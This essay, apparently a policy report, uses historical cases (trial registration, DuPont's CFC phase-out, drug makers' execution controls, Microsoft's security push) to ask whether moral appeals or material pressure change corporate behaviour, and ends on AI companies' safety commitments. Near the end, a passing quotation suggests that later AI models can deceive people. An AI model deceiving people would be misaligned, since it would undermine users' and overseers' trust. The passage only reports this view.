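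CISA's secure-by-design pledge grew from 68 signatories to more than 250, according to the agency's *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, and later to 367, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*. After six months, a CISA adviser told The Record that the pledge had exceeded expectations (*CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). Signatories also reported significant improvements of their own in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*.

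None of this evidence measures the effect of the pledge, because the companies reported their own improvements and there is no comparison group. CISA cites Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative as a leading example, but Microsoft announced that initiative in November 2023, six months before the pledge.

A better study should be feasible, because outsiders can check whether a product ships with a default password. Researchers could compare signatories' products with those of similar companies before and after May 2024. They would also need to account for which kinds of company signed early, since a company that had already budgeted for the security work could sign without spending more.

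### Publishing what factories release

King and Lenox could do their study only because chemical plants had to report what they released. The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 in response to the Bhopal disaster, requires factories to report their releases of listed chemicals every year, and the EPA publishes the figures. The reporting law doesn't limit how much a factory may release. Disclosure of this kind puts little pressure on a company until somebody reacts to it.

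The political scientist James Hamilton found that when the EPA published the first figures in June 1989, publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of about $4.1m in market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

A loss of $4.1m is small for a large manufacturer, so the share price may have mattered less to executives than embarrassment or seeing their own company's total for the first time. King and Lenox also point out that companies with unusually high emissions one year tend to improve the next, because an accident that inflates one year's emissions usually doesn't happen again. This may explain some of the later cuts at the 40 companies.

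The inventory made companies comparable because they all reported in pounds. AI companies' safety frameworks have no common unit, so an investor or customer who reads two may still not know which company is more careful.

### Publishing software flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can report it privately to the vendor or announce it publicly. An announcement helps attackers, but it also embarrasses the vendor and makes customers ask for a patch. A common compromise is to tell the vendor first and publish after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, has long used a period of 45 days.

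In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and three colleagues found that disclosing a flaw made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch about two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if undisclosed flaws each had a 1% chance of being patched each day, half of them would be fixed in about 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about 27 days.

In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2005) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when a flaw became public. This gives even a vendor that doesn't care about its users a reason to hurry, although software licences generally protect it from liability for the damage.

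The blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted data that Arora and colleagues had released and questioned the popular belief that disclosure speeds up patches. Its chart compares only how long publicly and privately reported flaws remained unpatched, so it has the same weakness as a comparison of Responsible Care members with non-members. If people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first, private reports will get faster patches even if publicity speeds up every patch. Arora and colleagues accounted for severity, so their estimate is more persuasive, though they could not randomly choose which flaws to publish.

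Disclosure works well here partly because the vendor knows which fault to fix, the fix usually has a modest cost, and everyone can see when it is finished.

### Three ways to make drug companies register trials

Suppose a drug company runs ten trials and publishes only the two that went well. Doctors will think the drug is better than it is. If the company has to enter each trial in a public registry before the trial starts, outsiders can at least see that eight are missing. *The ICMJE and URM* recounts that researchers had argued for more than thirty years that all trials should be published, largely on the ground that missing results harm patients.

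The moral case for registering clinical trials was strong and few people disputed it in principle, but most drug companies didn't act on it. A 1997 US law required registration only for certain trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. Bhatt (2008) reports in *Registration of clinical trials* that the industry at first resisted broader registration because it feared this would be burdensome and stifle competition.

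In September 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the main US registry before and after that deadline. The total, including studies that only observe patients, rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. The table shows trials that tested a treatment or other intervention.

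| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

Most of the increase came in the weeks around the deadline, and many of the new entries were not legally required. Federal law required companies to register only trials conducted under a particular kind of application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Other trials made up 4% of companies' entries in May and 45% of those they added over the next five months.

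Scandals over Vioxx and Paxil, drugs whose makers were accused of hiding safety problems, had raised public interest shortly before and could have caused some of the increase. But Zarin says in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that the surge began only with the journals' announcement. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that registrations in a Japanese registry peaked around the same September deadline, then fell below 40 a month for about two and a half years. That pattern fits a rush to enter old trials before a cutoff, and an American drug scandal seems unlikely to have produced it.

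Some companies did the minimum when registering trials. In May, 91% of Merck's entries used a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of naming the drug. By October Merck's figure had fallen below 1%, but GlaxoSmithKline's was still 21%. Companies could also choose to state a trial's main outcome, which prevents them from later picking whichever result looks best. Pfizer did this for 99% of its new trials and Novartis for 3%.

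Journals that helped write the rule also seem to have enforced it more consistently. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined randomised trials published in November 2010. In the journals that had written the rule, 38 of 39 reports gave a registration number, compared with half in journals that had endorsed it. Thirty-nine reports from one month is a small sample, however, and *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of trials in ten leading journals were unregistered, so enforcement was imperfect even there, at least in the early years.

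The journals' threat was effective because it was easy to carry out and hard to avoid. An editor could reject a paper that had no registration number without a hearing or an investigation. Companies wanted to publish in these journals because doctors read them, and academics needed the publications for their careers. The editors gave a moral reason for the rule, but companies could comply without agreeing with it.

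### The reporting law

In 2007 Congress expanded the duty to register and required sponsors to post the results of many trials, usually within a year of completion. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, so a sponsor that was a year late could in principle owe over $3.6m. It was unclear which trials the law covered until a new rule took effect in January 2017.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and either on time or late for 63.8%. The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018. DeVito and colleagues blame a lack of enforcement, since they found no sign of regulators taking action.

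Companies reported on time more often than any other type of sponsor. After DeVito and colleagues adjusted for other differences, companies' odds of doing so were about three times those of universities and similar sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, at 31.4%. A large drug company has full-time regulatory staff and needs to stay on good terms with the FDA for its next product, while a professor who has moved on to another project has less reason to go back and fill in the tables. Sponsors with experience of many registered trials were also far more likely to comply than those with few.

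Compliance was much better where the FDA had a product to approve. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found that sponsors posted results for 10% of trials behind newly approved neuropsychiatric drugs before the law applied and 100% afterwards. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* found a rise from 15% to 84% for high-risk heart devices. These increases somewhat exaggerate the law's effect, because the registry wasn't set up to hold results before the law. But publication of the drug trials also improved. Among those with disappointing results, 17 of 29 went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation before the law, compared with 1 of 6 afterwards.

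The overall figures are an unfair comparison of journals and legislatures, because registering a trial means filling in a form, while reporting its results takes more work and may reveal that a product failed. The 1997 law is a closer comparison, since it also concerned registration. It had been in force for years when the journals' deadline arrived, yet companies' registrations of trials in the category it covered still rose from 2,010 to 3,516 in under five months. Some of those trials were not for serious conditions, so the law had not required companies to register them, but the journals clearly got companies to register many trials that the law alone had not.

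On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, after finding that 29.6% of the studies the law very probably covers had no results in the registry. The FDA's commissioner said in the announcement, *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Trial Results* (2026), that sponsors have "an ethical obligation to make results public", whatever the effect on the share price. The FDA added a moral appeal to a legal demand, as the EPA had in its letters to Californian contractors, but it apparently left out a control group, so nobody will be able to measure the effect as precisely. The campaign group TranspariMED (2026) expects the reminders to bring out hundreds of missing results.

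By late April 2026 the FDA had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. It had imposed no fines. When campaigners petitioned for fines, it published its preliminary notices but refused to impose penalties, as Citeline reported in *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (2026). A sponsor that ignores the law still has little reason to expect a fine, so most compliance so far must come from other motives, including habit, a sense of duty and wanting to stay on good terms with the regulator.

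### Governments as customers

The journals succeeded by withholding something that companies wanted. A government can use its budget in the same way. In the 2000s, some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for energy use and other environmental features. The rules didn't bind private developers.

In a 2014 study, the economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel compared these cities with similar ones without such a rule. Private developers in the cities with a rule also began to build more to the LEED standard, and more local architects and other building professionals obtained LEED accreditation. This is likely because professionals learned the standard to win public contracts, which made it easier for private clients to find someone who knew it.

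Residents' concern for the environment may lead a city both to adopt the rule and to build green offices. Simcoe and Toffel tried to deal with this by matching cities on their characteristics and using statistical methods designed to isolate the rule's effect. Matching can't guarantee that residents of the matched cities cared equally about the environment. But the growth in local expertise supports their account, since one would expect it if the public contracts had changed the market.

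Software security standards could spread in the same way. A vendor that builds a more secure product for the government will often sell the same version to everyone else, because maintaining two versions is expensive. The government's standard would then protect customers who never asked for it, which is one reason to take an interest in how governments buy AI.

### When the seller certifies itself

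The US government has tried purchasing rules for software, but mostly by asking vendors to vouch for themselves. After hackers broke into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, President Biden ordered new purchasing rules in 2021. From 2024, vendors had to sign a form stating that they followed secure development practices. An order in January 2025 would have made them submit evidence for the cybersecurity agency CISA to check, but the Trump administration dropped that plan in June 2025. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement for the form and let each agency decide what to ask for. The rule was in force so briefly, and with so little checking, that it provides little evidence of what a lasting one could achieve.

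Defence contractors have followed a stricter version for longer. Those that handle sensitive information must meet 110 security requirements, and since late 2020 many have had to report a self-assessed score between −203 and 110. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. According to the US Justice Department, the company didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6m to settle the case, which a whistleblower had brought.

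Other contractors and universities have paid to settle similar claims. These cases show that some contractors misstate their security, but not how many, because investigators hear mainly about those reported by an unhappy employee. The cases also suggest that companies are tempted to report false scores because a low score can lose them a contract this year, while the government may never find out that a high one is wrong.

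The Defense Department has since decided to rely less on contractors' word. In November 2025 it began adding a new certification scheme to contracts, at first mostly with self-assessments. Under its schedule, many contractors with sensitive information would need a certificate from an outside assessor starting on 10 November 2026. The contractor chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor some reason to be lenient, but the assessor risks losing its own authorisation if it passes companies that should have failed.

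## Three corporate reversals traced step by step

*Process tracing* tries to explain why one company changed its policy, using the order of events and what the people involved knew, said and did. Statistical studies can't do this because they compare many firms. Suppose campaigners make the same moral argument to a company for ten years, and it always refuses. Then a large customer leaves, and a month later the company gives in. The argument hadn't changed, so the lost customer explains the timing better. If the company's costs had stayed the same and it had changed its policy soon after its directors heard a new moral argument, the argument would be the better explanation.

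In real cases, moral and interest-based pressures are hard to separate. New evidence of harm can strengthen the moral argument and make a law more likely at the same time. A moral argument can also persuade an investor or a government, which then makes refusal expensive for the company. Looking at what similar companies did, and at how much the company gave up, helps to tell the two pressures apart. DuPont, several drug makers and Microsoft all abandoned positions they had defended in public. Because they all gave way, their histories can't show how often such pressure fails.

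### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

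According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the company then pledged in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also asked lawmakers to wait two or three years for that research. A spokesman said that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8bn a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people.

DuPont's customers began to abandon CFCs in 1975, when Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in its spray cans. Other consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then phased out most use of CFCs in aerosols, but DuPont continued to resist rules on other uses. The Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* quotes the company's position in 1979: "No ozone depletion has ever been detected". In the early 1980s scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone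 loss, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and could not compete while CFCs remained legal.

By DuPont's account, world CFC production stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. Then it began to grow again, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effects of further growth and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Management accepted their advice that world production should not rise, and in September the company publicly supported an international limit. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC use by about half.

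In February 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs altogether. The chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists that included McFarland, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* adds the condition that DuPont would stop as substitutes became available.

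The senators' appeal failed, but the company reversed itself nine days after the panel's report, which suggests that new evidence prompted the change. Dwight Bedsole of DuPont told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Kevin Fay, who led the industry's lobbying alliance, gave a similar account of the industry's shift. According to the American Institute of Physics, he said that in 1980 the industry had expected careful research to disprove the theory, but that taking part in an international assessment in 1986 had changed its mind.

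However, the panel's report also changed DuPont's business prospects. Maxwell and Briscoe found that company officials expected the report to speed up the legal timetable. A vice-president, Malloy, warned colleagues that if DuPont didn't announce its withdrawal, other producers would announce theirs first. The report both met the condition in the 1975 pledge and made it riskier to keep producing, so we can't tell from the March timing which of these led to DuPont's reversal.

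Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made the real decision in 1986, and that profit was a major reason for it. After inflation, the price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, because the gas is a small part of the price. But nobody would pay extra until the law took CFCs off the market, so DuPont needed regulation to make its new products worth selling. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* grants that ethics played a role, but quotes a DuPont manager, Michael Parr, as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

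DuPont's later conduct fits this account fairly well. It argued against strict limits on HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. In January 1990, according to the Cry Wolf Project, it testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". By 1991, when its substitutes were further along, it was encouraging the US government to move faster. The pace DuPont wanted seems to have depended heavily on when its substitutes would be ready.

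The hope of profit can't be the whole explanation. DuPont had known of possible substitutes since the late 1970s, and European producers had much the same long-term interest in a market for expensive replacements, yet they accepted limits only reluctantly. Unlike most of them, DuPont in 1986 had its own scientists predicting serious ozone loss and faced a strict American law that might not bind its foreign rivals. An international treaty would at least restrict everyone. The profit was also uncertain. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market at $2.7bn a year, but reported that key substitutes were at least five years away and that Japanese and other firms were working on them too. Some electronics companies later switched to cleaning circuit boards with water and bought no substitute.

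Fear of liability is harder to support as a motive. To win a skin cancer case, a patient would have had to connect one tumour to one manufacturer's gas, which was close to impossible, even though a jury would have disliked a company that had promised to stop, received the evidence from its own scientist and carried on. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, don't list lawsuits among the company's motives.

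Smith considered the ethics of DuPont's strategy in a 1998 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. The best evidence for an ethical motive is that the company went further than any law required. The treaty required only a cut of about half, and the EPA did not call for a complete phase-out until September 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. But DuPont had made itself the judge of which research was credible, and for about eleven years it had found the research insufficient. Conscience may explain why it acted within days and why it chose to stop completely. But by then DuPont had decided that its future lay in other products, so keeping the promise cost much less than it would have in 1975. Nobody can tell what DuPont would have done if the same evidence had arrived when it had no prospect of a substitute.

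### Drug makers and executions

Campaigners against the death penalty had an unusual advantage because the companies already agreed with them. *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026) reports that the drug maker Abbott wrote to American prison authorities in 2001 asking them not to use its anaesthetic, sodium thiopental, in executions. Hospira, which Abbott later spun off, sent a similar letter. In that letter, quoted in Amnesty International USA's *Drug company stop using our product for executions*, Hospira stated that it did not support "the use of any of our products in capital-punishment procedures".

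These letters took the companies almost no effort and had little effect. Prisons bought the drug through wholesalers, and the manufacturers did not control where it went. Campaigners therefore had to get the companies to do something about the drug's use in prisons, and had no need to argue about whether that use was wrong.

Hospira was the only American maker of sodium thiopental. It had stopped production because of manufacturing problems and planned to resume at a plant in Italy. The Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay movement in Rome, raised the matter with Hospira's Italian subsidiary and with government ministers, and the British human rights group Reprieve also lobbied the Italian government. Italy then demanded that Hospira control the drug all the way to the final user.

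On 21 January 2011 Hospira announced that it would stop making sodium thiopental. In its statement, reprinted in *Hospira To Stop Manufacturing Sodium Thiopental* (2011), the company said it had never condoned the drug's use in executions, but gave a different reason for stopping production. It did not think it could keep wholesalers' stock from reaching prisons, and Italy might then hold it liable. A spokesman confirmed in the Los Angeles Times' *Maker of anesthetic used in executions is discontinuing drug* (2011) that Hospira would not take that risk.

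The new legal risk explains Hospira's decision better than its moral view, which had not changed. Hospira also wasn't selling the drug at the time, which made it easier to give up. Hospitals lost a useful anaesthetic as a result. The moral argument instead persuaded the Italian government, which had power over the factory.

#### Lundbeck's four months

Lundbeck, a Danish company, is a better test of moral pressure because no government was forcing it to act. Early in 2011, many states replaced sodium thiopental with pentobarbital in executions. Lundbeck sold pentobarbital in the United States as Nembutal, having acquired the drug almost by accident when it bought another company in 2009. According to Correctional News' *New Execution Drug Causes Uproar*, observers did not expect the Danish authorities to intervene, because the plant was in Kansas.

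In March the chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, told shareholders that the drug was not financially important. The company had thought about withdrawing it, but doctors had asked the company not to, because some patients with severe seizures needed the drug. Campaigners suggested a milder remedy, contracts that would bar distributors from selling to prisons. Wiinberg rejected this too, saying "we don’t believe it will work and we will not do it," according to Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Danish Company Rejects Capital Punishment but Won’t Stop US Execution Drug* (2011).

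On 1 July Lundbeck (2011) announced something very similar. It would supply Nembutal only through a specialty pharmacy, review every order and refuse prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Buyers would have to sign a form promising not to resell the drug without permission or make it available for executions.

The moral argument was much the same in July as in March, but more people were making it. In May the Danish pension fund Unipension sold more than $8m of Lundbeck shares, according to the World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *Pressure mounts on Lundbeck to halt supply of execution drugs*, and Denmark's largest fund, ATP, asked the company to explain itself. Doctors wrote an open letter in *The Lancet* saying they were "appalled at the inaction of Lundbeck". Executions with the drug continued, reaching about a dozen by June. The Death Penalty Information Center (2011)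 reported that Wiinberg then said Lundbeck was willing to try to stop the misuse even without a guarantee of success.

Maya Foa of Reprieve told IPE, a magazine for pension funds, that investors had been "a crucial factor". Lundbeck's investor relations officer replied that foreign investors had shown almost no interest, though the company had considered the Danish funds' views along with others'. Both had reasons to slant their accounts, since Reprieve wanted other investors to follow Unipension and few companies like to admit that a shareholder forced them to act.

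Lundbeck had little money at stake. Norway's government pension fund owned 0.68% of the company, a stake worth $25m, so the whole company was worth about $3.7bn. Unipension's shares were therefore roughly 0.2% of it, too little for their sale to do much damage. Nembutal brought in less than 1% of Lundbeck's sales. The larger danger was to its reputation among the doctors who prescribed its other medicines and among Danes, most of whom oppose the death penalty. On the eve of the announcement, Wiinberg called the drug "financially irrelevant" in the Wall Street Journal's *Lundbeck won't pull controversial drug* (2011), and said it was very important to do the right thing and to be open about it.

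Lundbeck may also have wanted to act from the start and needed time to find a workable method. Its communications director said in The Intercept's *Pfizer’s Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) that the company took only five months to rebuild its distribution system after learning of the misuse, and that keeping the drug available to patients was difficult. Reprieve's staff met the company in Copenhagen, and Foa remembers it acting in good faith. But if the company was already looking for a solution in March, Wiinberg's flat refusal is strange. More likely, Lundbeck disliked the misuse of its drug all along, and publicity made it work harder on the problem.

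This is still a success for moral pressure, since Unipension and the doctors complained because they thought the executions were wrong. As in Greenpeace's campaign against Coca-Cola, a moral argument threatened a company's reputation by persuading other people. But giving way cost very little. None of the drug makers earned as much as a third of its revenue from prisons, and a company that did might have answered the same letters differently.

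#### From Lundbeck to Pfizer

In December 2011 the European Union began requiring official approval to export certain drugs that could be used in executions. Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, call European governments the "true change agents" in the shortage. This description fits Hospira's exit and Britain's earlier export ban. It fits Lundbeck less well, because the European rule came five months after Lundbeck introduced its own controls and would not have covered a factory in Kansas. Algar (2013), then Reprieve's director, praised the drug makers for "straight up moral choices", which describes Lundbeck better than Hospira.

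Shareholders with small stakes continued to get results. In 2013 a Danish pension fund for doctors sold its €6.4m stake in Hospira because the company would not answer questions about another execution drug, potassium chloride. IPE reported that Hospira then agreed to keep that drug out of American prisons after talks with the Dutch fund ABP, which managed €281bn but held only about €4m of Hospira's shares. The following year campaigners persuaded a German investment firm, DJE Kapital, to sell its shares in Mylan (Ward 2014, *Mylan faces investor pressures over use of drugs in US executions*). Lain puts the sale at $70m. Mylan later adopted controls as well.

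In May 2016 Pfizer (2016) published its own restrictions. Pfizer had not been known as a supplier of execution drugs until it bought Hospira in 2015, and Hospira had already prohibited the use of its products in executions, but newspapers still treated the announcement as a milestone. Foa told The Intercept that Pfizer had wanted a solution from the moment it bought Hospira. Reprieve had by then worked with about two dozen companies, so Pfizer could copy methods that Lundbeck had needed to invent. Complying also became easier as more companies joined, and it became more embarrassing to hold out.

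#### How far the supply was cut off

WHYY's *Pfizer says it’s blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* reported that Pfizer's announcement put every federally approved manufacturer's drugs off limits for executions but would have little immediate effect. Many states were already using compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order under looser rules. A Texas prison spokesman expected no disruption. Missouri bought from a pharmacy with 1,892 regulatory violations, according to Lain, and about a dozen states passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret.

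States also got round the manufacturers' controls. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017) reported, as Nebraska was preparing an execution, that Pfizer had demanded its drugs back from states planning executions. The distributor McKesson sued Arkansas that year, alleging that the prison service had used a doctor's medical licence to disguise an order as a normal medical purchase. The state's supreme court let the executions proceed, and Arkansas killed four men in eight days. But in 2018 a Nevada judge barred the state from using a drug made by Alvogen.

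The controls did make executions harder and more expensive. California had publicly estimated that the drugs would cost $4,193 per execution, but according to its internal records, one compounding pharmacy would charge between $133,080 and $150,000. Executions in the United States fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016. Juries were also passing fewer death sentences, and prisoners were challenging lethal injection in court, so the drug shortage accounts for only part of the decline.

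The effect on executions did not last. *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (Lotz, 2026) counted 24 executions by early September 2026, with ten more scheduled. Florida carried out its twentieth of the year on 19 November, a state record (Death Penalty Information Center, *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year*, 2026). Texas and Tennessee both used pentobarbital that autumn (Miller and Mesa, *Map of States With Most Executions*, 2026). Lundbeck had sold Nembutal to Akorn at the end of 2011 (Fox News, *Danish drug maker sells drug used in US executions*), on terms that kept the controls in place. Campaigners changed how the large manufacturers behaved, and that change has lasted, but the states found other sources because they needed only one willing seller.

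### Microsoft and the worms

Unlike DuPont and the drug makers, Microsoft had to change how it designed a product it meant to keep selling. Since the late 1990s, security researchers had complained that it endangered its customers by shipping software with risky features switched on. Windows 2000 Server, for example, installed Microsoft's web server, IIS, by default, so some owners were running a web server without knowing it. Microsoft fixed individual flaws but continued to compete mainly on features and release dates.

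In 2001 two worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, exploited flaws in Microsoft's web server, IIS. Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours on 19 July, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. Nimda followed on 18 September and also spread by email. The next day John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advised businesses hit by both worms to start looking at other web servers right away, including Apache, which was free and already ran more websites than IIS. His argument was about cost, since companies using IIS had to keep installing urgent patches.

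Microsoft's first response took fairly little effort. In October it offered customers free help with security, and Scott Culp, who managed its security response centre, published an essay blaming researchers who released detailed instructions for attacks. Windows XP went on sale the same month, advertised as the most secure Windows yet. In December researchers revealed a flaw that let an attacker take over an XP computer over the internet, and the FBI's infrastructure protection centre issued its own warnings about it.

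On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing". He told them that when the choice was between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security". His public-spirited reason was that people would come to depend on computers as they do on electricity and water, and he mentioned the terrorist attacks of the previous September. He also gave a commercial reason. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, a set of products for running services over the internet, and customers would not use it if they didn't trust the company with their data.

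The US Air Force was one of the customers complaining. In March 2002 USA Today reported that its chief information officer, John Gilligan, had met senior Microsoft executives and warned them that the Air Force would give its business to companies with more secure products. The warning became public two months after the memo, so it is better evidence of why Microsoft continued than of why it started. In 2004 the Air Force merged dozens of separate Microsoft contracts into one and had the company deliver Windows with standard secure settings.

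The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 helps to separate the effect of harm to users from that of commercial pressure. It spread through Microsoft's email program, Outlook, to millions of computers and destroyed files on many of them. Microsoft released an update that blocked dangerous attachments but didn't stop work on new products. The harm to users was comparable to that from the 2001 worms, but most offices had no easy replacement for Outlook, whereas a company could replace IIS with Apache for free. This suggests the risk of losing customers mattered more than the harm. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2002 Microsoft had also suffered several embarrassments in a row, and officials were much more worried about attacks on infrastructure after September 2001.

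Liability was a weaker threat because software licences offer companies protection from it. In January 2002, a panel of the US National Academies suggested that lawmakers consider making software companies liable for breaches, but Congress did not do so.

In February 2002 Microsoft stopped new development on Windows and trained about 8,500 people in secure programming. They then reviewed old code, worked out how someone might attack each component, and switched off features that most customers didn't need. The company had expected this to take a month, but it took about two and cost roughly $100m. In 2004 Microsoft made a formal version of the process, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for most of its products.

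Windows Server 2003 came out in April 2003, later than planned, and no longer installed the web server by default. Microsoft's engineers counted 24 serious security bulletins in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. Those figures come from the company and have no comparison group, but they are closer to a measure of safety than the number of companies that sign a pledge. The review also missed a flaw, present even in the new server, that the Blaster worm used in August 2003. Microsoft accepted a second delay only after this second crisis, when it moved engineers off the next version of Windows to work on a free security update for XP that turned on a firewall by default.

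Microsoft earned almost $8bn in the year of the memo, so $100m was a little over 1% of its profit. The delay was potentially more serious, but no competitor could have taken over the Windows market in two months.

| Case | Moral argument | Material pressure | What changed just before the reversal | Cost of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1986–88 | CFCs endanger people everywhere; the company had promised in 1975 to stop if research showed this | Prospect of strict US law; profit from substitutes if the law removed CFCs | In 1986, the ozone hole and the company's own modelling; in 1988, proof of ozone loss over the Northern Hemisphere | Moderate: an ageing, barely profitable business, but replacements still years away |
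| Drug makers, 2011–16 | Medicines should not kill; the companies already agreed | For Hospira, liability in Italy; for Lundbeck, damage to its reputation | Italy's demand for control to the final user; share sales, doctors' protests and a workable way to restrict sales | Low: under 1% of Lundbeck's sales, and a drug Hospira was no longer making |
| Microsoft, 2002 | Insecure products expose customers to harm | Customers could move to other web servers or refuse to trust .NET | Two worms, Gartner's advice and a serious flaw in Windows XP | About $100m and a delayed product, with no rival ready to take the market |

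## AI safety commitments and what came before them

AI developers have mostly answered appeals about safety with promises, and most of those promises required little of the companies at the time. Moral arguments preceded nearly all of them, so it is more useful to examine what else happened shortly before a company agreed, and whether similar appeals failed when nothing else had happened.

### The open letters and the White House

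On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They argued mainly on moral grounds, objecting that a few companies were exposing everyone to serious risks and writing that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but no government was preparing one.

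No laboratory announced a pause. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he criticised the letter and didn't present this as a response to it. Meanwhile, Musk was starting a competitor, xAI.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Its moral claim was at least as alarming as the one in March, but it contained no request for companies to do anything.

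Amodei still thinks the March letter came too early. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he argues that the models of 2023 couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their dangers was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He says he came to favour a slower pace in 2026 because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and because of that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. DuPont explained its own reversal in a similar way, as a response to new evidence after years of argument had failed to change its position.

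The US government had more success than the letter writers. In May 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris told the heads of four AI companies that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, and said the administration might support new laws. On 21 July seven companies promised to let outsiders test their models before release, protect the model weights, share information about risks, and label AI-generated audio and images. Eight more joined in September. The White House announced the second group in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and said in the same passage that the administration was moving "urgently on regulatory action". At the end of October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

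The argument about danger hardly changed between March and July, but by July a government that could regulate the companies was making it. The government also asked for much less than the March appeal had. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that the companies might already be following most of the terms, and OpenAI had hired outside experts to probe GPT-4 before releasing it. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments did not tie the decision to release a model to its test results, or settle when a company should publish its weights. The second omission probably made it easier for Meta, which gave away the weights of some advanced models, to sign alongside companies that kept theirs secret.

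### Safety frameworks and summit deadlines

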